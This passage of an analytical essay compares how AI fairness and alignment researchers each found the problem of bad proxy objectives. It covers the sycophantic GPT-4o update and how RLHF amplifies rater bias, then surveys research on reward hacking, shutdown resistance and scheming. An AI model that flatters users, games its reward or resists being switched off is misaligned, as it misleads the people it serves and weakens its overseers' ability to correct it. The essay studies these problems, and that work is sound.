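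LaCroix's account brings the fields together partly by broadening the meaning of alignment. Hubinger and colleagues' original definition concerns a gap between what designers intend and the objective they specify, and it does not cover conflicts between designers and residents. Someone who keeps that definition can agree with all of LaCroix's proposals and still regard most of them as remedies for a different problem.

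### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots are a test case because developers train them partly on people's ratings and then optimize their behavior to earn higher ones. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

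OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and chose to release the model because of the positive results from users.

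OpenAI called this an early assessment and had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The episode still meets Großmann's condition for calling something misaligned. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew a product that users had rated well.

Like healthcare cost, the ratings fit the fairness definition of a biased label. The label $Y$ is a rating, the target $Y^*$ is the quality of the answer, and $G$ is whether the answer agrees with the user. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with the user than to other answers of the same quality, then $Y$ still depends on $G$ once we know $Y^*$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites evidence of this pattern from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more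 likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues then work out what happens to such a bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimizes a chatbot against a reward model. In an idealized version, training changes the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ according to

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

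where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the chatbot before this training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 73% of the time, which in the standard model of comparisons makes its reward higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the chatbot will agree 54% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$, 76%.

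A model that only predicted ratings would reproduce the raters' bias, much as the hospital's model reproduced unequal spending. Optimizing a chatbot against those predictions can amplify the bias because it changes which answers people receive. The amplification also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with the false belief before training. If it never did, the formula would leave its rate of agreement at zero.

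The researchers tested public reward models on factual questions for which users had suggested wrong answers or challenged the chatbot's reply. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that endorsed the user's mistake earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ answers increased sycophancy on these prompts as $n$ grew and reduced it on the others. The effect of optimization on truthfulness therefore depended on the direction of the reward's bias.

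Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a misconception will favor answers that confirm it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

Ratings can also be a poor guide to what happens after the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher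 in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

The experiment measured intentions rather than later behavior. It also had no neutral chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Even so, participants approved more of the chatbot that left them less inclined to apologize.

The person on the other side of the quarrel has an interest in that apology but never rates the chatbot, so the case involves LaCroix's principals axis as well as his objectives axis. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may correct for praise that users later resent, but it still counts only users' satisfaction. The statement also points out that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. LaCroix would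 expect this difficulty, since he argues that alignment becomes harder as a system serves more people for more purposes.

OpenAI's account gives no evidence that GPT-4o was reward-seeking in Højmark's sense. Training can make flattering answers more common without giving a model any representation of the people who rate them. The episode can therefore be a case of both a biased label and outer misalignment even if GPT-4o did not learn to pursue reward, which is the trait that most clearly separates a capable agent from a risk score.

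### Where the problems overlap

A proxy label failure is a case of outer misalignment when designers want one thing and train a system on a biased record of it. The hospital's cost label and ChatGPT's user ratings are both examples, and the same kinds of repair apply to them. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at its original 30% but not reduce it further. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which the chatbot might learn to evade. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) takes its repair directly from fairness research, building fairness constraints into the reward model to correct demographic bias in people's preferences. It proves that the reward model's fairness carries over to the language model trained on it.

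A proxy label failure can also occur without outer misalignment, and vice versa. If an advertising platform wants engagement, its ranking may fail its users without being outer-misaligned. Conversely, the question-answering system that kidnaps people to get easier questions may have had perfectly accurate labels for its answers. If its reward is to blame, the fault is in what the reward left out, which an audit of the labels would not find.

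## Whether the communities found the problem independently

Fairness and alignment researchers may have reached similar accounts of bad proxies because one group learned from the other, because both learned from the same earlier source, or because each worked the problem out from its own cases. If each worked it out independently, people would probably have noticed bad proxies even if alignment research had never existed.

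### What independence means

The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "multiples" for similar discoveries that scientists make independently. Some are nearly simultaneous, while in other cases a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years before. Merton thought that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. This idea was itself a multiple, and he named Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had come upon it.

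Two groups can be independent to different degrees. The weakest test is that their papers do not cite each other. This is easy to check but proves little, because people use ideas they don't cite. A stricter test is that nobody worked with both groups, and the strictest is that the groups did not draw on a common source. Merton would not have expected many discoveries to pass the strictest test, because he argued that scientists who are far apart find the same thing when much the same social and intellectual forces act on them.

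Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's idea on the citation records of more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index,

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. If these are 100, 20 and 80, the paper scores 0.4. A high score suggests that researchers now cite the paper in place of the work it built on. Li and colleagues count high-scoring papers as versions of one discovery if they have the same most-cited reference. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, each reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems within a year of each other.

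In Merton's statistical model, the number of versions of a discovery follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if versions arose from many small, independent chances. If the average were one version per discovery, ten versions would occur about once in 10 million discoveries. Li and colleagues found more large clusters among 12,564 influential papers than a Poisson distribution predicts, and the same pattern in three collections compiled without the index, including Merton's own list of 264 cases. Breakthroughs therefore tend to come in several versions, but the versions do not appear to result from independent chances.

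If *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) is right, the index is another poor proxy. That would not affect the other three collections. Even if the index is sound, it cannot identify discoveries that lack a common source, because Li and colleagues group papers by their common source.

It can also be hard to say whether two people discovered the same thing. Economists usually credit Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras with discovering marginal utility independently, but John Hicks complained in 1934 about the three being classed together. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* discusses a strict test by the historian of economics Don Patinkin, who asked whether an idea was the "central message" of an author's work. By this test, he concluded that neither Michał Kalecki nor the Stockholm School had anticipated Keynes. The paper criticizes the test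 for neglecting the sociology of knowledge. The test is still useful here because some early works mention bad proxies only in passing, while others are mainly about them.

### Precursors from 1960 to 1996

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that pursue the wrong goal. He imagined a machine that learns to win a war game. If the rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. He compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns.

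Alignment researchers now know Wiener's article, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quotes it in *Human Compatible* (2019). But some readers encountered the ideas before they read Wiener. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes that the article strongly overlaps with what the forum had already discussed about AI risk.

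Three more precursors appeared within about two years. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, first stated Goodhart's law while writing about monetary policy. The same year the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programs, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. This is now known as Campbell's law. The three men worked in different fields, so their work looks like one of Merton's multiples, in which several people make the same discovery independently.

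All three wrote about people who change their behavior in response to a measure. This makes them closer precursors to the criticism of engagement and to alignment research on reward than to the hospital study, where the cost label was biased before anyone responded to it.

Fairness researchers had closer precedents in statistics and data mining. Passi and Barocas quote the statistician David Hand, who wrote in 1994 that turning a client's problem into a statistical question is among the hardest parts of an analysis. They also quote Usama Fayyad and colleagues, who wrote in 1996 that much of the effort in applied data mining can go into formulating the problem rather than refining the algorithm. Data miners worried about formulation because they wanted to avoid mistakes and misapplications, while fairness researchers, two decades later, asked who is harmed by a bad formulation.

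### Three lines of work after 1990

GroupLens, one of the first recommender systems, used ratings rather than clicks. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, it let readers of online discussions in the mid-1990s rate posts with a single keystroke and then predicted their ratings. Two of its researchers, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan, later criticized how their field judged success. In *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* (2006), they and Sean McNee pointed out that a travel recommender could score well for accuracy by suggesting places the user had already visited. In *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016), Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen continued the criticism, urging designers to listen to users as well as watch what they do.

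Public criticism came from inside the industry too. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then at Google, circulated slides that asked colleagues to respect users' attention. He later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group.

In fairness research, Barocas and Selbst circulated their account of target variables in 2014. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned that medical records show who sought care and received a diagnosis, so a model that appears to predict illness may partly predict those things. The hospital study followed in 2019.

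In alignment research, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very capable system with a badly specified goal could be catastrophic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the concern closer to ordinary machine learning. It covered reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its reward, and negative side effects, which occur when designers leave something that matters out of the objective. Hubinger and colleagues named the problem "outer alignment" in 2019, but by Patinkin's test they did not discover it, because their paper is mainly about models that develop their own objectives.

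| Year | Fairness | Recommender systems | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | | GroupLens predicts users' ratings | |
| 2006 | | McNee, Riedl and Konstan | |
| 2013 | | Harris's slides | |
| 2014 | Barocas and Selbst, first version | | Bostrom |
| 2016 | Barocas and Selbst, published version | Ekstrand and Willemsen | Amodei and colleagues |
| 2017 | Mullainathan and Obermeyer | | |
| 2019 | Passi and Barocas (January); Obermeyer and colleagues (October) | | Hubinger and colleagues (June); Russell (October) |

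Recommender researchers were criticizing their measures years before the main alignment works appeared, so they cannot have taken the idea from those works. Dates are weaker evidence for fairness research, because important texts in both fairness and alignment appeared in 2014. *Science* received the hospital study on March 8, 2019, about three months before Hubinger and colleagues published their paper, so the study did not take the idea of outer alignment from that paper, though work by Bostrom or Amodei could have influenced it.

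### Links between fairness and alignment

The citations give no sign that the fairness researchers drew on alignment research. The main text of the hospital study lists 45 references, none of them to alignment research, Goodhart, Kerr or Campbell. Obermeyer and colleagues cite other fairness work, including Barocas and Selbst, Passi and Barocas, and the Oakland policing study, along with Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2017 paper. Passi and Barocas list 43 references, none on alignment. None of the hospital study's four authors wrote any of the alignment works in the table.

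These fairness papers therefore pass the tests for citations and shared authors, but they are part of one conversation, so they do not count as independent discoveries of the problem.

Whether the two groups drew on a common source is less clear. The title of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's 2021 paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, echoes Kerr, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Kerr in their work on incomplete objectives, so the two groups share at least one source. But the 2021 paper came two years after the hospital study. Its title shows that Mullainathan and Obermeyer knew Kerr's article by then, not that the article led them to the cost label. Their abstract also describes the mechanism as "distinct from others in the literature".

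Alignment researchers did read fairness research. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Jacobs and Wallach, and write that their results "dovetail" with a growing literature linking harm from AI to shallow measurement of complex values. But they took their model from economics, particularly work on incomplete contracts. An employment contract cannot specify what a worker should do in every situation, and designers have the same trouble specifying an AI system's reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the fairness work as a parallel finding, and their proofs do not depend on it.

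### Links through recommender systems

Recommender research connects the other two fields, largely because some researchers worked in more than one field. Mullainathan co-wrote the hospital study and later the model of impulsive and deliberate preferences. Moritz Hardt co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning* and the attempt to estimate what Twitter users value. Obermeyer and colleagues cited a paper by two Netflix employees and pointed to companies that predict consumer behavior as a precedent for developing better labels, though other researchers were criticizing the same industry for choosing its labels badly.

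A paper's reference list may not show its authors' ties to alignment research. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021) has 16 references, including Jacobs and Wallach and Ekstrand and Willemsen, but none on alignment. Yet its first author, Smitha Milli, had co-written *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and other alignment researchers. Its acknowledgments also thank Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments for alignment problems.

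Milli's two papers also use similar methods. *Inverse Reward Design* treats the reward that designers write down as evidence of what they want, and the Twitter paper treats clicks and replies as evidence of what users value. The similarity might come from Milli's earlier work, or it might equally come from statistics, where researchers routinely estimate hidden quantities from visible ones.

A more direct exchange began on May 7, 2019, when Vendrov and Nixon published *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supported much alignment research. They proposed that the movement work on recommender systems, mainly because they thought this would help align much more capable AI. Researchers could test ways of learning human values on millions of real users. They could also see whether the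 methods withstood manipulation, because companies and intelligence agencies already try to influence rankings. Vendrov and Nixon took at least part of their diagnosis from public critics, since the post opens with a quotation from the Center for Humane Technology.

In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding a commenter's point that the evidence tying recommender systems to concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". If alignment researchers repeat public critics' claims of such harms, their agreement adds no evidence for those claims. Merton cautioned that even independent researchers sometimes make the same error.

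Contact with public critics continued when Harris appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement. The host afterwards asked listeners to research recommender alignment, according to a listener's forum post, *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast with Tristan Harris*, which also cites Vendrov and Nixon's proposal.

Vendrov and Nixon went on to co-write *What are you optimizing for?* with Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Hadfield-Menell. In it, Stray and colleagues acknowledge borrowing from alignment research and define a "recommender alignment problem" of matching recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society. But they did not need alignment research to find the failures, which companies had already noticed.

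Stray and colleagues mainly borrowed remedies from alignment research. They suggest using inverse reward design to infer what designers mean by a combination of metrics, and teaching systems users' values through continuing interaction instead of occasional surveys. Their other proposals have mixed origins. The measures of well-being come from public policy. The example of participation is a food delivery charity, where drivers, donors, recipients and staff built models of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to balance efficiency against equity. Stray and colleagues also propose showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking whether they are happy with it. They trace the reasoning behind this proposal to alignment research, political philosophy and bioethics.

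Published records understate these contacts. According to a footnote, Vendrov and Nixon's employer had their names withheld from earlier versions of the paper, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite it with three authors instead of five. Anyone who looked for shared authors in that version would have missed the two who wrote the forum proposal.

Recommender systems, in turn, gave alignment research a familiar example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call them perhaps "the clearest demonstration" of harm from the gap between what people can specify and what they want. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses systems that maximize clicks to argue that an AI system may change people's preferences to make them easier to predict. By around 2020, alignment researchers and critics of recommender systems were exchanging examples and methods, so neither group's later work counts as independent confirmation of the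 other's.

### The case that others would have found it anyway

The earlier record suggests that the diagnosis did not depend on alignment research. Wiener, Goodhart, Kerr and Campbell had published its main elements by 1976, and recommender researchers were criticizing their own measures in 2006. The hospital study grew out of economics and fairness research. Its researchers mainly needed data. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that outsiders seldom see a commercial algorithm's training data, objective function and prediction method, so they can only guess why it treats groups differently. Once a hospital provided the records, someone who understood mismeasurement could compare cost with illness. This fits Merton's conditions for a discovery, since the tools had become available and public concern about biased algorithms had drawn researchers to the subject.

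Vendrov and Nixon reached a similar conclusion about remedies for recommender systems. In their model, aligned recommenders are inevitable because companies will invest heavily once somebody shows that they are practical and profitable. They estimated that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years would bring that point about three years closer. In their most optimistic case, a single breakthrough paper would bring it five years closer, and in their most pessimistic case, extra researchers would make no difference. These are guesses, and Vendrov and Nixon put the chance that their model was badly misleading at about 30%. They thought the most serious objection to their proposal was that companies would likely solve the problem anyway.

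### The case that alignment research made a difference

Merton warned against reading too much into inevitability. It holds only under conditions that nobody has identified well, and historians see the people who made a discovery but not those who tried and failed. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that three groups each have a probability $p$ of noticing a problem within a decade, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one notices it is

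$$1 - (1-p)^3.$$

If $p$, each group's independent chance of noticing the problem, is 0.9, removing one of the three groups lowers the chance that at least one notices from 99.9% to 99%. If $p$ is 0.3, that chance falls from 66% to 51%. All three groups noticed bad proxies, which suggests that $p$ is high, but this history includes fairness, recommender and alignment researchers because they noticed. Other fields may have relied on bad proxies for decades without anyone noticing.

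A published discovery can also have little effect. Wiener published in one of the world's most widely read journals, yet half a century later developers were still using cost and clicks as proxies without asking what those measures left out. Merton observed that a finding is more likely to enter a science if several people make it, because any single announcement may go unnoticed. He called the extra discoveries redundant "but not necessarily superfluous". Alignment research may therefore have helped to spread a diagnosis that others had already made. Stray and colleagues' paper provides direct evidence of this for recommender systems, but there is none for the hospital algorithm.

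Alignment researchers also made the diagnosis more general. Fairness studies showed that particular labels were wrong for particular purposes, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to prove when any incomplete objective must eventually do harm, whatever the system is for. Economists had studied incomplete contracts, but those bind people, who usually have some common sense and some limits, whereas the theorem concerns a machine that has neither and keeps optimizing.

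### Parts of the alignment agenda without a counterpart

Some alignment problems arise only with systems that act on their own. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy as the robot works, which requires that the robot not prevent people from doing so. They cite *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which analyzes when a machine has a reason to let people turn it off. Critics of the hospital algorithm did not have to consider whether a model might resist correction or develop its own objective. The closest counterpart to inner misalignment outside AI is probably an employee who follows instructions only while the manager is watching.

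Other ideas from alignment research have also reached recommender research. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalizing an AI system for making the world very different from how it would have been without the system. Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifting users' tastes works in much the same way. Carroll's co-authors include Hadfield-Menell and Russell, so independent invention is unlikely.

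Merton might have replied that somebody else would have had these ideas eventually. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining. The claim is very hard to refute, because if nobody outside alignment research ever analyzed a machine's reasons to resist being turned off, Merton could say that others had no need to once the analysis was in print. A simpler explanation is that fairness researchers and critics of recommender systems were studying products already in use, which gave them no reason to ask whether a machine would resist being turned off.

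## Why AI ethics and alignment research stayed separate

Researchers who study labels that hide patients' needs and those who study rewards that a machine can exploit have mostly not read each other's work, although the two problems are similar. Two recent studies measured this separation, but both compare AI ethics with AI safety as a whole. AI safety includes alignment research and also topics such as protecting image classifiers from tampering, so the studies' figures are only a rough guide to alignment research.

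### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as mixed if it matched both safety and ethics keywords, and an author as mixed if their papers, taken together, matched both.

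Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. But this figure appears to leave out the 51% of these authors who were mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. If there were 100 collaborations between safety researchers, these percentages would imply 36 across the fields and 77 between ethics researchers. Then 177 of 213 collaborations would be within one field, which is 83.1% without counting any that involve mixed authors.

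The figure therefore describes authors whose papers matched only one set of keywords. If they had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within their own field, so their preference for their own side is strong. But more than half of the regular authors had published on both sides by this measure, which is loose because one stray keyword is enough to count an author as mixed.

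The researchers also counted the steps needed to get from one author to another through shared papers. They found that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs connect within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, a modest but statistically clear gap. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the fields fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the whole network rather than the split between safety and ethics.

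### Who refers to whom

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers for signs that researchers learn from the work of people they have never written with. Half the papers came from the AIES and FAccT conferences, and half from an existing collection of safety papers and the output of 35 safety labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

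| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

A paper in the coexistence mode mentions the other field's concerns alongside its own but does not discuss that field's arguments. A confrontational paper rejects the other field's framing of the problem, for example by arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. A bridging paper builds something that serves both fields. Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

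Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves to check the language model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of papers on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If raters agree on 70% of papers and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.4. At first it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is modest. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but those figures no longer measure independent agreement.

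The sizes of the three small categories are therefore uncertain. The main result is more certain, because even if three times as many papers belonged in those categories, more than 85% would still be disengaged. The researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also counts a paper as disengaged if its author had no reason to mention them. For example, someone proving how fast a learning algorithm converges does not need to cite research on hiring. The study also has no baseline, such as how often other neighboring fields cite each other.

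The papers that did engage with the other field were mostly about which values a system should serve. Roughly 31% of confrontational and bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modeling, the training of a proxy for human judgment, appeared in 38% of confrontational papers, 25% of bridging papers and 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 91 confrontational and bridging papers worked on making models robust to attack, compared with one in five disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields meet most directly on value alignment, which includes what a system's objective should be. The fields were thus least separate on the problem of proxies, though most papers on it still ignored the other field.

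### Different origins and places to publish

Different people started the two fields. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, whose concerns Amodei and colleagues turned into a technical program in 2016. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to attribute it to an institution that repeats old inequalities.

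They also published in different places. FAccT and AIES have been peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how safety researchers came to rely on preprints and on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". When he asked some alignment researchers in 2023 why they avoided mainstream conferences, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write papers for those conferences, and that they were too busy.

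Separate venues are a good explanation for the low citation rates. An ethics researcher who read everything at FAccT would have missed Vendrov and Nixon's proposal about recommender systems, which appeared on a forum. The timing also fits, because the venues were already separate in 2020, when Roytburg and Miller's data begin. Separate venues are a poorer explanation for hostility, because people who merely publish elsewhere have no special reason to attack each other. Yet among papers that referred to the other field, 5.5% of those from ethics confronted it, compared with 0.9% of those from safety. Separate venues also don't always prevent contact, as the exchanges through recommender research show.

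### Money and effective altruism

Alignment research also developed with its own donors. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community held together by effective altruism, concern about human extinction and longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter morally as much as people today. Its members sustain it through online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A computer science student could join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, find the forums, take a job building language models and spend evenings reading posts about how to make them safe, all without needing to meet anyone from AI ethics.

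Funding strengthened this community. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, made large grants to it before FTX went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. US government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so many nonprofits depend on a small circle of donors who know one another and the researchers.

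Funding of this kind can sustain a field that has little contact with neighboring fields, since a researcher's next grant does not depend on persuading them. It also caused resentment among ethics researchers who struggled to raise money. It is less clear whether it caused the separation. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth, so their account cannot show that AI ethics was socially any more open. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their analysis but acknowledge that it may be one of the main causes of confrontation. Neither publication study compared researchers with similar interests but different funders, which would test the effect of funding more directly.

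### Standards of evidence

Ethics researchers usually start from a system in use and ask whom it has harmed, while alignment researchers often start from an argument about what a more capable system would do. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue for starting from real failures. They took three problems from the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues and looked for real cases of each. The paper appeared online in 2024, but its newest references date from 2020.

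One problem is how a system can explore safely while it learns. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its human operator was looking at a phone. In alignment terms this looks like absent supervision, in which a system has to behave safely when nobody is watching it, but Uber's managers could review how operators behaved and rarely did. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could override the autopilot, as alignment researchers recommend, but relied on it too much to be ready to do so.

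Their third problem, how to supervise a system when checking its work is expensive, led them to a proxy. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. When regulators approved a dramatically effective new drug after results in only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer. Four patients were too few to change Watson's advice. When the program closed, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

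Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should test their lists of safety problems against real cases, and that a definition of accidents based on what designers intended leaves out everyone else affected. They chose a few cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases show that the technical vocabulary can miss the cause of an accident, but not how often it does. Dobbe (2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

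Alignment researchers can reply that a method based on past accidents gives no warning of kinds of accident that have never happened. Waiting for case studies would be reckless, on this view, if the first serious failure of a very capable system might be impossible to recover from. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

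This disagreement has narrowed since Raji and Dobbe wrote, because alignment researchers can now experiment on systems that show some of the behavior they used to predict, as Højmark and colleagues did with OpenAI's o3. Critics now question how researchers interpret these experiments. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when a close group of hopeful scientists read too much into what they saw. The critics who wrote the paper take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

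### Politics and the likelihood of catastrophe

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything people can, grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. TESCREAL stands for a set of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say the racism, ableism and other prejudices of that tradition are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the systems this movement produces harm marginalized people and concentrate power, and that its members avoid accountability by talking about safety and benefiting humanity. Someone who accepts this argument would see alignment research as part of the problem, and so would have little reason to collaborate with alignment researchers.

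The paper and Ahmed and colleagues' study of the safety community both appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's introduction as saying that a few wealthy industrialists appear to constrain what computer scientists can publish. Neither paper is a neutral survey, though that does not make either one wrong.

One reply is that the history of an idea does not settle whether it is true. A machine might resist being turned off regardless of what the first people to worry about this believed. Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures suited to each. This practical recommendation does not depend on the history, and many alignment researchers could accept it. However, it would not prevent bad proxies, because the hospital algorithm had one well-defined task and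 still failed many of the sickest patients.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*) also find a difference of values. They describe alignment research as broadly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and ethics research as giving priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. But they suggest that many quarrels stem from a factual disagreement. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build systems they cannot control, whereas ethics researchers have tended to think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future.

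Disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe could divide people who share every value. Suppose two people both want to save as many lives as possible, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. If one puts its probability at 10%, the expected loss is 800 million lives, but if the other puts it at one in ten million, the expected loss is 800. The second person will reasonably prefer to work on hospital algorithms and may suspect the first of exaggerating, while the first will find it hard to understand why anyone would choose that career.

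### The argument about distraction

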